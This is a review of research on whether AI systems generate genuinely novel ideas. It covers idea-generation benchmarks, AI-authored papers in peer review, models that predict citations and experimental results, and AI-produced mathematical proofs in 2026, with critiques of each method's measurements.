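*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of innovation with measured performance. AI agents devised and programmed their own methods for seven problems from recent machine-learning competitions, such as predicting rainfall from satellite data and making a trained model forget particular images. The methods then ran on hidden test data.

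score = 100 × (agent's result − baseline result) / (best human result − baseline result)

An agent that only matches the baseline scores 0, and one that matches the best human entry scores 100. The best agent averaged 9.3 across the seven problems. It scored 43.1 on the rainfall problem and averaged 3.7 on the other six. The models date from early 2025 or before, so today's agents would probably score higher.

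An LLM judge, OpenAI's o1, rated each solution's innovativeness from 1 to 5. These ratings had a rank correlation of −0.06 with performance, so solutions rated more innovative worked no better than the others. The judge may still have been right about innovation, because effectiveness is not a measure of novelty, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey. The highest score on any problem, GPT-4o's 47.5 for rainfall, probably came from adapting a type of network whose code is easy to find online.

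Performance also depends on how well an agent can program. When GPT-4o was given ideas from leading papers and top human entries, its average score fell from 5.4 to 3.5. These ideas had already worked for people, so the agent must have had trouble carrying them out. Over many attempts, the human ideas did raise the chance that at least one attempt would succeed. A single failure by an agent like this is therefore weak evidence against an idea.

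### Running the experiments automatically

Newer models can carry out many of their own ideas, which makes it possible to test hundreds. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system in which a model writes ideas in plain language, a model turns each one into code, and a computing cluster runs the experiments. The two tasks were to improve a small model's answers to maths problems and to train a small language model as quickly as possible. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for its own ideas, 84% of the maths ideas and 90% of the fast-training ideas ran successfully. When GPT-5 wrote the code for Sonnet's ideas, the figures were 42% and 78%.

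The system searched for better ideas in ten rounds of 50 or 80. In each round, the model combined the strengths of earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline, and also proposed completely new ones. The best result for each task was well above the baseline:

| Result | Maths accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best AI idea | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human solution | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

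The human maths solution came from a student on a Stanford course, and the training record came from a public competition. The maths score may be slightly inflated, because the search chose ideas by their accuracy on the same problems. Si and colleagues did not test whether the improvements carry over to larger models or other data.

Most of the ideas were much less successful. Those that changed the maths training algorithm, rather than its settings, scored below the baseline on average, with a mean accuracy of 44.5% to 46.5% depending on the model that proposed them. The search succeeded because it could test hundreds of ideas and build on the few that worked. A high failure rate is a much bigger problem when each idea takes a person 100 hours to carry out.

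The best ideas were not necessarily very new. The winning maths method was a standard training algorithm with two components removed and its settings carefully tuned. Some other ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months. The models had no access to a literature search, so they may have reached these ideas independently, but the ideas were no longer new to the field.

Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for ideas that performed well. This raised the average result but not the best one. When the task was to train a language model quickly, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 of 128 were. The model had learned to repeat safe ideas that were easy to program.

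Reinforcement learning with real experiments can also be expensive. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimate that one training run involving 25,600 proposals would cost more than $16 million. They instead have an LLM predict how well each proposal would work, based on records of real experiments. Occasionally, they carry out some of the proposals with the highest predictions and add the results to the records, which discourages the model from exploiting errors in the predictions. They also penalize repeated proposals and reward less common approaches.

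They used this method to train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, and compared it with GPT-6 Sol on language models that neither had worked on. The table shows results for models that write text one word or word fragment at a time. The gain is the average improvement in predicting text, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Source of proposals | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
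| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 earlier results | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | 17.1 | 39% |

GPT-6 Sol is far more recent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more than half of its proposals made performance worse when it wasn't shown earlier results. The trained model's average gain was nearly three times that of GPT-6 Sol with earlier results, yet it won only 52% of their direct comparisons, so it must have won by larger margins than it lost by. Lin and colleagues counted a proposal as new if it did not repeat the starting design or an earlier attempt, so their results can't show whether any were new to the field.

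### AI-written papers under peer review

Peer reviewers judge the idea along with the experiments and the writing. In the best-known test, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, 2026), Lu, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by the AI Scientist to an ICLR 2025 workshop with the organizers' permission. The system produced the ideas, code, experiments and text without human edits. But people selected promising outputs at each stage and chose the final three papers for their fit with the workshop's topic, correct code and proper formatting.

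The workshop reviewed 43 papers, and its reviewers knew that some came from an AI but not which ones. One of the three AI papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, while the other two fell short. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted the first, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI paper that passed.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three typical papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, one or none would get in about 22% of the time. Three papers are therefore too few to show whether the AI's papers were worse than the usual submission.

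The successful paper tested whether an extra term in training would help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported a negative result. The workshop had invited such results, so the idea's failure did not count against the paper as it might have elsewhere. Acceptance is weak evidence of novelty, because reviewers weigh many other qualities and seldom search for an earlier match as hard as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did. Lu and colleagues concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, and they list naive or underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures. *The AI Scientist-v2*, an earlier paper on the system, also acknowledges in its abstract that the system struggles to generate genuinely novel ideas.

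Agents4Science, a conference held online in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three LLMs reviewed the remaining 253, and the 79 with an average score of at least 4 out of 6 went to a human expert. The organizers accepted 48, or 19% of the complete submissions.

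Authors reported how much of the work the AI had done. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of acceptances. This implies that about 12% of them were accepted, compared with 21% of the rest, though a gap of this size could be chance. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes the system behind one of the accepted papers, counts five accepted papers as fully AI-generated, while the organizers' percentage implies about seven. On either count, most of the accepted papers had more human help. People tended to contribute more to the hypothesis and experimental design than to the analysis and writing, so in many cases the idea may have been partly theirs.

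Originality was only one of four qualities that the LLM reviewers assessed, and the reviewers differed in strictness. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. Some authors complained that their AI could not get beyond the templates it was given, and human reviewers found some of the work technically correct but uncreative. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar weakness in economics, where AI-generated papers trailed human ones by 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality but by only 0.90 in execution. That comparison requires judging an idea separately from its execution, which the execution study suggests is difficult.

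AI systems can now write papers faster than people can review them. One system, FARS, produced 100 in 228 hours, according to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026). *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) used an automated reviewer to compare AI papers with human submissions to ICLR 2025. The reviewer recommended accepting 41% of papers by Claude Code, 22% of those by FARS and 13% of those by Codex. It was lenient towards human papers, recommending 52% of those that the conference had rejected. Since even these did better than the papers from any AI system, a general preference for AI writing is unlikely to have inflated the AI papers' scores much.

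An AI-assisted paper has since passed review at a main conference. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes the paper, which the artificial-life conference ALIFE accepted for a talk in 2026. It is about training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. The AI system automated parts of the research, but people checked and edited the manuscript before submitting it. They were also extending an existing method, so we can't tell from the acceptance how much of the novelty came from the AI.

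## Can ideas be scored against research published later?

A time-split evaluation compares a system's ideas with papers published after a cutoff date. If other researchers later pursued an idea successfully, it was probably worth proposing. Carrying out one idea can take a researcher a hundred hours, but this method uses the work of a research community that already tests thousands of ideas every month.

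### How HindSight works

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, scored 200 machine-written ideas on ten AI topics, using June 2023 as the cutoff. The method has three steps:

1. Generate. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, wrote 100 ideas with retrieval. For each one it read a seed paper, identified an open problem and proposed a method, looking up other papers from before the cutoff as it went. It wrote another 100 ideas knowing only the name of the topic.
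2. Match. An embedding model, SPECTER2, compared each idea with 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025. Of the 20 most similar papers, those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 counted as matches.
3. Score. Each matching paper has an impact score, and the idea receives the highest of these. An idea with no match gets 0.

The impact score combines citations and prestige:

impact = 0.6 × c + 0.4 × v

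Here, c is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the least-cited paper in the collection gets 0 and the most-cited gets 1. The value of v is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, also rated every idea from 1 to 10.

| Measure | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Average HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Median HindSight score | 0.403 | 0 |
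| Ideas with at least one match | 81% | 42% |
| Judge's overall rating | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Judge's novelty rating | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Judge's feasibility rating | 7.68 | 7.09 |

The ideas written with retrieval scored 2.5 times as high on HindSight as those written without it, while the judge's ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly. Among the ideas written with retrieval, those the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower on HindSight (rank correlation −0.29). For ideas without retrieval, the correlation was −0.14, which could be chance. Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that sound novel but never turn into real research. For example, the judge gave 8 out of 10 to a proposal to use game theory to align systems of several AI agents, but the proposal matched no later paper.

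### What earns a high score?

Suppose the most-cited paper in the collection has 10,000 citations and the least-cited has none. A paper that has 50 citations and appeared at one of the seven leading conferences then scores 0.6 × 0.005 + 0.4, or 0.403. A paper that has 1,397 citations but did not appear at any of them scores 0.084.

The median score for ideas with retrieval was also 0.403. Without the conference bonus, a paper would need about two-thirds as many citations as the most-cited paper to reach that score, so nearly all of the median must be credit for the venue. The bonus also accounts for nearly all of the average impact score across the whole collection. About 8% of the papers appeared at the seven conferences, which contributes 0.032 to the average, and Jiang reports an average of 0.03. HindSight therefore mostly measures whether an idea resembles at least one paper from a leading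 conference.

Taking the highest score also rewards ideas that match many papers. Ideas generated with retrieval matched 9.0 papers on average, compared with 3.3 for the others. If 8% of papers come from leading conferences, nine papers picked at random have a 53% chance of including at least one of these, and three papers have a 22% chance. An idea in a crowded area could therefore score well without anticipating any particular paper.

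The size of the gap also depends on the similarity threshold. SPECTER2 gives almost any two AI texts a similarity between 0.91 and 0.98. At a threshold of 0.93, nearly every idea has a match and the retrieval system's lead shrinks to a factor of 1.1. At 0.965, the lead grows to a factor of 3.8. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two systems well. The retrieval system stays ahead across this range, but the factor of 2.5 has little meaning by itself.

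The score doesn't check whether an idea was new in June 2023. A system could copy a method from a May 2023 paper and match several of that paper's follow-ups. This could favor the retrieval system, which started each idea from a recent paper, because text that stays close to a real paper tends to resemble later papers on the same subject. Jiang could test for this by scoring the seed papers. If they also averaged about 0.3, the retrieval system's advantage would show only that it stayed close to its sources.

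### Did the model already know the answers?

A fair test requires a model whose training data ends before the cutoff. Jiang uses Llama 3.3, whose training data runs to December 2023, six months after the cutoff. The model may therefore have been trained on papers from the second half of 2023 that the evaluation treats as future work. Jiang mistakenly describes these six months as a safety margin against leakage.

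Jiang's main example of a successful idea falls in this gap. The model proposed an adapter framework for controlling image generators with several kinds of input, which matched *IP-Adapter* with a similarity of 0.977. That paper, which had 1,397 citations, describes a small add-on that lets an image generator follow a reference picture as well as a written prompt. It came out on 13 August 2023, two months after the cutoff and four months before the end of the model's training data. The model may have come up with the idea independently, but the match can't be used as evidence of foresight.

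Both systems used the same model, so leakage alone doesn't explain why retrieval helped. But a seed paper might lead the model to draw on a follow-up in its training data, which would help only the retrieval system. Papers from the leaked months have also had the longest time to collect citations, and HindSight doesn't adjust for a paper's age. Rescoring the ideas against papers from 2024 onwards would remove the known overlap and leave two years of research to match.

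Date limits on retrieval don't prevent this kind of leakage, as *Ground, Iterate, Trace* also notes. *RATIO* (2026), a benchmark for searching the literature for research ideas, takes the stricter approach of using test papers from January to May 2026, after the release of every model it evaluates. In its pilot experiments, splits that ignored dates gave substantially higher scores.

Leakage is hard to measure by comparing a model's results on old and new papers. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models could predict which of four award tiers a conference had given a paper. Seven of the models did better on papers from 2025 than on papers from 2021 to 2024, even though memory should have helped with the older ones. GPT-5 mini rose from 8.6% on the older papers to 32.0% on the newer ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 47.2% to 29.5%. The two sets of papers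 may differ in difficulty. Many of the scores are also below the 25% expected from guessing, so failures to complete the task may affect the scores more than memory does.

Leakage can also come from the data supplied with the question. In a citation prediction task, Ye and colleagues gave the models examples of older papers with their citation counts as of October 2025, nine months after the cutoff. Those counts might reveal which topics had recently become popular.

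The safest approach is to store a system's ideas before the papers they will be compared with exist. Each new model needs a new cutoff, followed by a wait of months or years. A June 2023 cutoff, for example, is no use for testing today's models, because they have learned from much later research.

### Recovering a published idea

Some benchmarks score a system against one particular idea instead of accepting any match. *AI Idea Bench 2025* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,495 AI papers published after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ends. Each is paired with earlier papers that inspired it. A system receives the topic and the content of those earlier papers, and tries to produce the later paper's idea.

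One of the tests is multiple choice. An LLM reads a generated idea and picks the most similar of four options: the target paper, two of the papers that inspired it, and one paper that resembles many of the targets. Each system submits two ideas and passes if the LLM picks the target for either one. Random choices would pass 1 − (3/4)², or 44%, of the time. The ideation system from the Stanford study passed 57% of the time when the LLM compared motivations, but only 45% when it compared experiment plans. The AI Scientist's rates were 61% for motivations and 38% for experiment plans. These systems seem to have had some success in finding the problem that researchers would address next, but little in finding the method.

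Qiu and colleagues also propose a novelty score, with a formula that appears to be upside down:

novelty = (1 + distance from later papers) × citations of later papers / (1 + distance from earlier papers)

Under the published formula, an idea's novelty score falls by a third when its distance from earlier papers rises from 0.2 to 0.8. This may be a printing error, but a system optimized for the formula as published would learn to imitate earlier papers.

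IdeaBench applies a similar approach to medicine and biology. Qiu and colleagues report that it contains the titles and abstracts of 2,374 biomedical papers and 29,408 of their references. They object that an abstract leaves out much of the motivation and experimental design, so a comparison with it is incomplete.

A well-chosen list of references also gives the model a large hint, because finding the papers that lead to a discovery is part of the work of making it. *Reconstruction* (2026) asks models to recover a paper's idea from its bibliography, and treats this as a controlled test of how well they understand the literature. Its developers plan to judge new ideas by novelty, feasibility and impact instead of by how often they match a known paper.

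Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the model less of a hint in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* The model reads about recent work on one of 52 machine-learning topics and makes five forecasts of what researchers will do next. An LLM judge compares each forecast with the ten most similar papers from roughly the next four months. It scores each paper from 0 to 3 on how well the problem matches, how well the method matches, and how specifically the paper carries out the idea. A paper counts as a match if its problem and method scores add up to at least 5 and its specificity score is at least 2.

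When the models worked from a one-paragraph summary of recent research, at least one of GPT-4.1's five forecasts came true in 76% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reached 95%, but its forecasts were much broader. Across the models that Li and colleagues checked for breadth, the broadest forecasts came true 41% of the time and the narrowest 21%. A forecast that researchers will make language models more reliable, for example, is almost certain to come true but doesn't help anyone decide what to work on.

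This complicates Jiang's claim that ideas failed to match because they were too vague. HindSight compares the wording of whole texts, so a sweeping proposal may not closely resemble any one abstract. But an LLM judge that checks whether a paper fulfils a forecast may find that a broad forecast fits many papers. The effect of vagueness therefore seems to depend on how the matching works. Human annotators also disagree about what counts as a match. When eight of them judged matches for an earlier version of the benchmark, their agreement had a kappa of only about 0.14.

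### Ideas nobody else had

Time-split tests like HindSight reward ideas for being predictable, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by originality. A brilliant idea proposed by a system in June 2023 would get a HindSight score of 0 if no researcher thought of it in the next 30 months, while an obvious next step that several teams were already working on would probably score well.

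Jiang calls this problem conformity bias and considers it an acceptable trade-off, because anticipating real research trends is worth measuring even if it is only part of idea quality. Jiang also accepts that a score of 0 doesn't make an idea bad, since researchers may pursue it later or have published it outside the ten topics.

This is a reasonable defence of the score, but not of the conclusion about LLM judges. If HindSight favours predictable ideas, its scores should correlate negatively with even perfect novelty ratings. The correlation of −0.29 could mean that the judge overrates ideas written in impressive language, that HindSight underrates original ones, or both. Experts could investigate this by checking the unmatched ideas against literature published before June 2023 and carrying out a sample of them.

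Even a real match between a system's idea and a later paper has limited value. If other teams would have published the same idea six months later, a system that proposes it today saves the field at most six months. That could still be a large gain across thousands of projects. A real match would also show that the system can reach ideas researchers consider worth pursuing, which a high novelty rating from a judge can't establish.

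### Predicting which papers will succeed

A model can also be tested on recognizing promising research rather than producing it. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) trained a small neural network to predict a paper's citations from its date and an embedding of its title and abstract. For papers from 2021, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with citations over the next five years. On 62,555 papers from early 2024, the correlation with two-year citations was 0.58, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o without special training.

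Some of this success may come from recognizing popular fields. Li and Jacobson deliberately did not adjust citation counts for field, so a model could do fairly well just by learning that machine-learning papers get more citations than pure mathematics papers.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, removed much of this advantage by pairing papers from the same field and period. They trained models on 720,341 pairs to pick the paper with more citations. The best model was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4. On papers from 2025, after the period covered by its training pairs, it reached 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training. Training also helped when both papers were by the same faculty member, so the model had learned more than which authors are famous. However, one paper in each pair had significantly more citations than the other, and pairs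 with closer citation counts would be harder to judge.

The models in both studies also read abstracts of finished papers, which usually mention the results. Knowing that a method worked makes it much easier to predict whether people will cite it, but nobody has that information when choosing among ideas.

Citations measure attention as well as merit. Without further training, the best model from Tong and colleagues also predicted which of two papers had received more attention online, with 86.3% accuracy. It predicted reviewers' scores about as well (88.5%), so it had also learned something about quality, or at least about what reviewers like. But a paper can attract attention because its topic is fashionable, its authors are well known or it provides a convenient tool. Ye and colleagues warn that measures like citations may miss important work whose influence grows slowly. Wang, Veugelers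 and Stephan found that novel papers tend to appear in less-cited journals, which suggests that HindSight may undervalue such papers because it gives so much weight to prestigious venues.

Selecting ideas by predicted citations doesn't seem to make them more novel. Li and Jacobson had Claude Haiku 4.5 combine pairs of papers into 32 proposals, and used either their citation model or Haiku to choose the best. They compared each winner with a single proposal written without selection. GPT-5.4 rated the proposals on a ten-point scale, and the table shows the average difference in ratings.

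| Quality | Chosen by predicted citations | Chosen by Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.01 | +0.69 |
| Technical soundness | −0.06 | +1.10 |
| Significance | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| Clarity | +0.24 | +0.86 |

The proposals Haiku chose scored higher on every measure, but this may be because Haiku and the language model that scored them have similar biases. Selecting proposals by predicted citations raised their significance scores and left their novelty scores unchanged, as might be expected, since the model predicting citations was trained to recognize work that becomes popular.

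Tong and colleagues used their citation judge to train a model that proposes ideas. Three LLMs judged the ideas, which nobody carried out, and chose the trained model's over the original model's 81.5% of the time. The figure was still 73.0% when the judge used in training had not learned from citations, so most of the improvement did not depend on them.

### Predicting the results of experiments

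Experimental results are less affected by fashion than citations are. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two AI methods and asked which would perform better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from older papers and let it search the literature up to June 2024. On 1,585 newer pairs, it was right 77% of the time, while models without this training did no better than guessing.

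Authors usually report that their own method beats the alternatives, so a model could score well by learning to pick the newer method. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method had won. They also added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing methods, which did not mislead the model.

The comparison with people is less certain. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time and the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time. The difference is seven pairs, which could be due to chance. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each judgement, much less than a researcher would spend before committing to a project.

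Wen and colleagues then tested the system on unpublished ideas from the Stanford project, about half of them written by AI. Researchers had already carried out the ideas, and the system had to predict whether each one would beat its baseline. It was right in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6%. Leakage is very unlikely, because neither the ideas nor the results had been online. An idea didn't need to resemble anyone else's work to count as a success. But with only 33 cases, guessing could have produced this result, and always giving the same answer might have been right more than half the time.

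Other tests of this kind do not always require a model to forecast. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) draws 9,722 ideas from 1,918 language-processing leaderboards, but puts 80% of each year's ideas in the training set and the rest in the test set. A model can therefore train on results published in the same year as those it has to predict, or later.

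Lessons from earlier experiments seem to help language models predict the results of new ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses more than 2,600 experimental records from nine research settings, such as training a model or making it run more efficiently. Giving language models lessons from past experiments raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the results of new experiments in the same setting by 0.27. When a system used such predictions to decide which experiments to run, its best improvement was 15.8% larger. A model that predicts results well might never propose an original idea, but it could help researchers decide which of a system's many proposals to try first.

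## Do confirmed discoveries show that AI had new ideas?

A prediction can suggest that an idea will work, but only a proof or an experiment can confirm it. In 2026 AI systems settled dozens of well-known open problems in mathematics and computer science. Their developers checked many of the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step against a small set of logical rules. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is true, provided that someone has translated its statement correctly into Lean's language.

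Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the theorem was already known, whether the method is new or where the method came from. Lean would also accept a proof of Pythagoras's theorem. A famous problem's history gives some evidence of novelty. If specialists have worked on a problem for decades, they would probably have noticed a published solution, so a correct proof almost certainly contains something new. This inference is much weaker for an obscure problem. People posed all these problems long ago, so only the method or the answer can be new.

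### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

According to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly.

The model found two proofs. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) traces one of them to a programme that Morrison helped to develop as a research mathematician. Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined "lasagna modules", which extend a method for distinguishing knots (Khovanov homology) to four-dimensional spaces. People supplied this tool and the general strategy, while the model supplied the spheres and the calculation that distinguishes them. In *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*,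 杨 (2026) explains that the model built surfaces from pairs of parallel doughnut shapes with opposite orientations, and showed that the corresponding elements of the lasagna module are independent of each other.

Lean has checked only the other proof, which counts monopoles, the solutions to a set of equations from physics. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) adds that the Lean proof covers a single exotic sphere, while OpenAI's six papers conclude that there are infinitely many. Either result disproves the conjecture. But Lean has not checked the proof that draws most clearly on earlier human work, and Morrison has invited other mathematicians to help formalize it.

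### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Experts have traced the origins of this proof in much more detail. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of an input is the average squared change in the output when that input flips. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial has low degree and its output varies enough, at least one input must have substantial influence. The conjecture implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer.

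*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) credits the mathematics to a non-public Anthropic model. Turturean chose the problem and, at a company called Physical Superintelligence, built the system in which many copies of the model worked together. Four specialists, paid by neither company, then studied the proof and wrote a guide to it. The table summarizes what *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) concluded about the proof's main steps.

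| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| Give each input string a set of weights that limits how far the output can change | Known bound by Agarwal and Ben-David |
| Turn the polynomial into a yes-or-no function by cutting it at a threshold | Similar to a plan by Lovett and Zhang |
| Relate the average weights to the largest influence | New inequality |
| Prove the inequality with determinants | New argument that strengthens a lemma by Reimer |

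The weights work as follows. For a yes-or-no function, any set of flips that changes the answer must have a total weight of at least 1. The cost c of an input string is the sum of all its weights. The new inequality is

largest influence ≥ 4 × (average of 1/c over "yes" strings) × (average of 1/c over "no" strings)

Both averages include all strings, counting strings of the other kind as 0. One example is a function of two inputs that answers "yes" only when both are 1. Flipping either input of the "yes" string changes the answer, so each input must have a weight of 1, and the cost is 2. The three "no" strings each cost 1. The right-hand side is 4 × 1/8 × 3/4, or 0.375. Each input has an influence of 0.5 because flipping it changes the answer for half of the strings.

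Lovett and Zhang had hoped to finish the proof with a different inequality, but it used the costs of only one kind of string and turned out to be false. Including both kinds fixes this problem, but Blanc and colleagues point out that earlier work already implied an inequality of that sort. They consider the averages the new part. Strings whose output lies near the threshold have enormous costs, so a bound based on the highest cost would be useless, but these strings contribute very little to an average of 1/c.

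To prove the inequality, the model had to find a rearrangement of the "yes" strings that satisfied several conditions at once. Repairing an arbitrary rearrangement doesn't always work. The model instead added up all rearrangements with plus and minus signs, so that many cancelled, and showed that a suitable one must remain. Blanc and colleagues call this step "magical" and know of no simpler argument.

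The model also started from the literature. Before it proposed any of the main statements, it retrieved Reimer's lemma and a related inequality and set itself the goal of extending them to weights. It then proposed the new inequality without a proof, and completed the first full proof on the third day. Turturean reconstructed this order afterwards, so the details may not be exact. But proposing a statement and then looking for a proof is very close to having a research idea. In Boden's terms, this looks like exploration with some combination.

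### Fourier transforms and the October release

A Fourier transform breaks a signal of N values into its frequencies. Since the 1960s the standard method has taken about N log N steps. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a faster algorithm, one of 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. It lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. For a million values, and ignoring constant factors, that saves roughly one step in three trillion. The result was remarkable for improving on N log N at all, rather than for its practical use.

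The next advance was much larger. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a November proof by OpenAI that the right power is one half, at least when counting linear operations. For a million values, again ignoring constant factors, this reduces the count from about 20 operations per value to 4.5. OpenAI also proved that no method of this kind can do better.

It is harder to tell what is new in the October results than in the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. When the results came out, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. One partial exception was the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". But Moshkovitz also found many of the proof's citations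 irrelevant or confusing, which makes it harder to work out where the other steps came from.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Even when experts agree that a method is new, they may disagree about who had it first. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the work took 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, that is about 100 years of agent time.

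Much of the groundwork was public. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians had long added artificial forces to make fluids behave strangely, and that in 2013 Hou and Luo simulated a fluid inside a cylinder, a promising scenario for the related Euler equations. A model that had learned this literature could have built on it without any private help.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes this account. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. OpenAI says its effort began on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit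 controversy* (2026).

The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because people can hear about a project without seeing any of it. If there were 100 plausible approaches, a rumour that a particular one works would save a system most of its search, and the proof would contain no copied text. But strong mathematicians and strong models working from the same papers may well arrive at the same method independently.

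The agents' complete instructions and logs would show whether people suggested the method, but not why OpenAI chose this problem that week or what its staff had heard. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao has described. The proof shows that they had a powerful method of their own, but it came too late to establish who had the earlier idea first.

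Two AI companies can also reach the same result at nearly the same time. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, on 23 November, and that OpenAI released one later the same day. Anthropic proved a somewhat stronger bound, so OpenAI did not simply repeat Anthropic's result.

### The Erdős problems

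Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and some attracted so little attention that nobody noticed when they were solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. As tokenfeed's *an ai disproved a math problem humans sat on for 80 years* recounts, the model had in fact found solutions already in the literature. This was useful work, but the model discovered only that the problems had already been solved.

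Google DeepMind tested the whole list more systematically in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). An AI agent tried 700 problems that a public database listed as open. Experts could clearly grade 200 of its proposed solutions:

- 137 were fundamentally wrong.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the problem that Erdős could not have meant.
- 13 were correct and meaningful.

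The team found solutions to eight of the 13 problems in earlier papers. The other five solutions seemed new. The team concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. It also warned that a model could reproduce a proof from its training data without anyone noticing.

Tao and other mathematicians keep a running public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates solutions with no known earlier solution from those with one, and an entry can move to the second group whenever someone finds an earlier solution.

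A better-known Erdős problem gives stronger evidence of novelty. The problem is how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For nearly 80 years, most experts believed that arrangements resembling square grids were close to the best possible, but an OpenAI model found better ones in 2026. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematicians who checked the proof were struck by the model's patience. Few people had looked for a counterexample, and even they would probably have abandoned such a tedious construction without some sign of success. The novelty may therefore have come partly from persisting with an approach that people would have thought unlikely to work. The outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, so they could not judge how it chose that approach.

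The human contribution varies too. Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample, which anyone can check by hand, to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about when polynomial maps can be reversed. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki says in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* that finding it took more than a one-line prompt. By contrast, Anthropic says that for one of its results on the Riemann hypothesis, a staff member with no mathematical training simply asked Claude to make a serious attempt.

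### A hypothesis about bacteria

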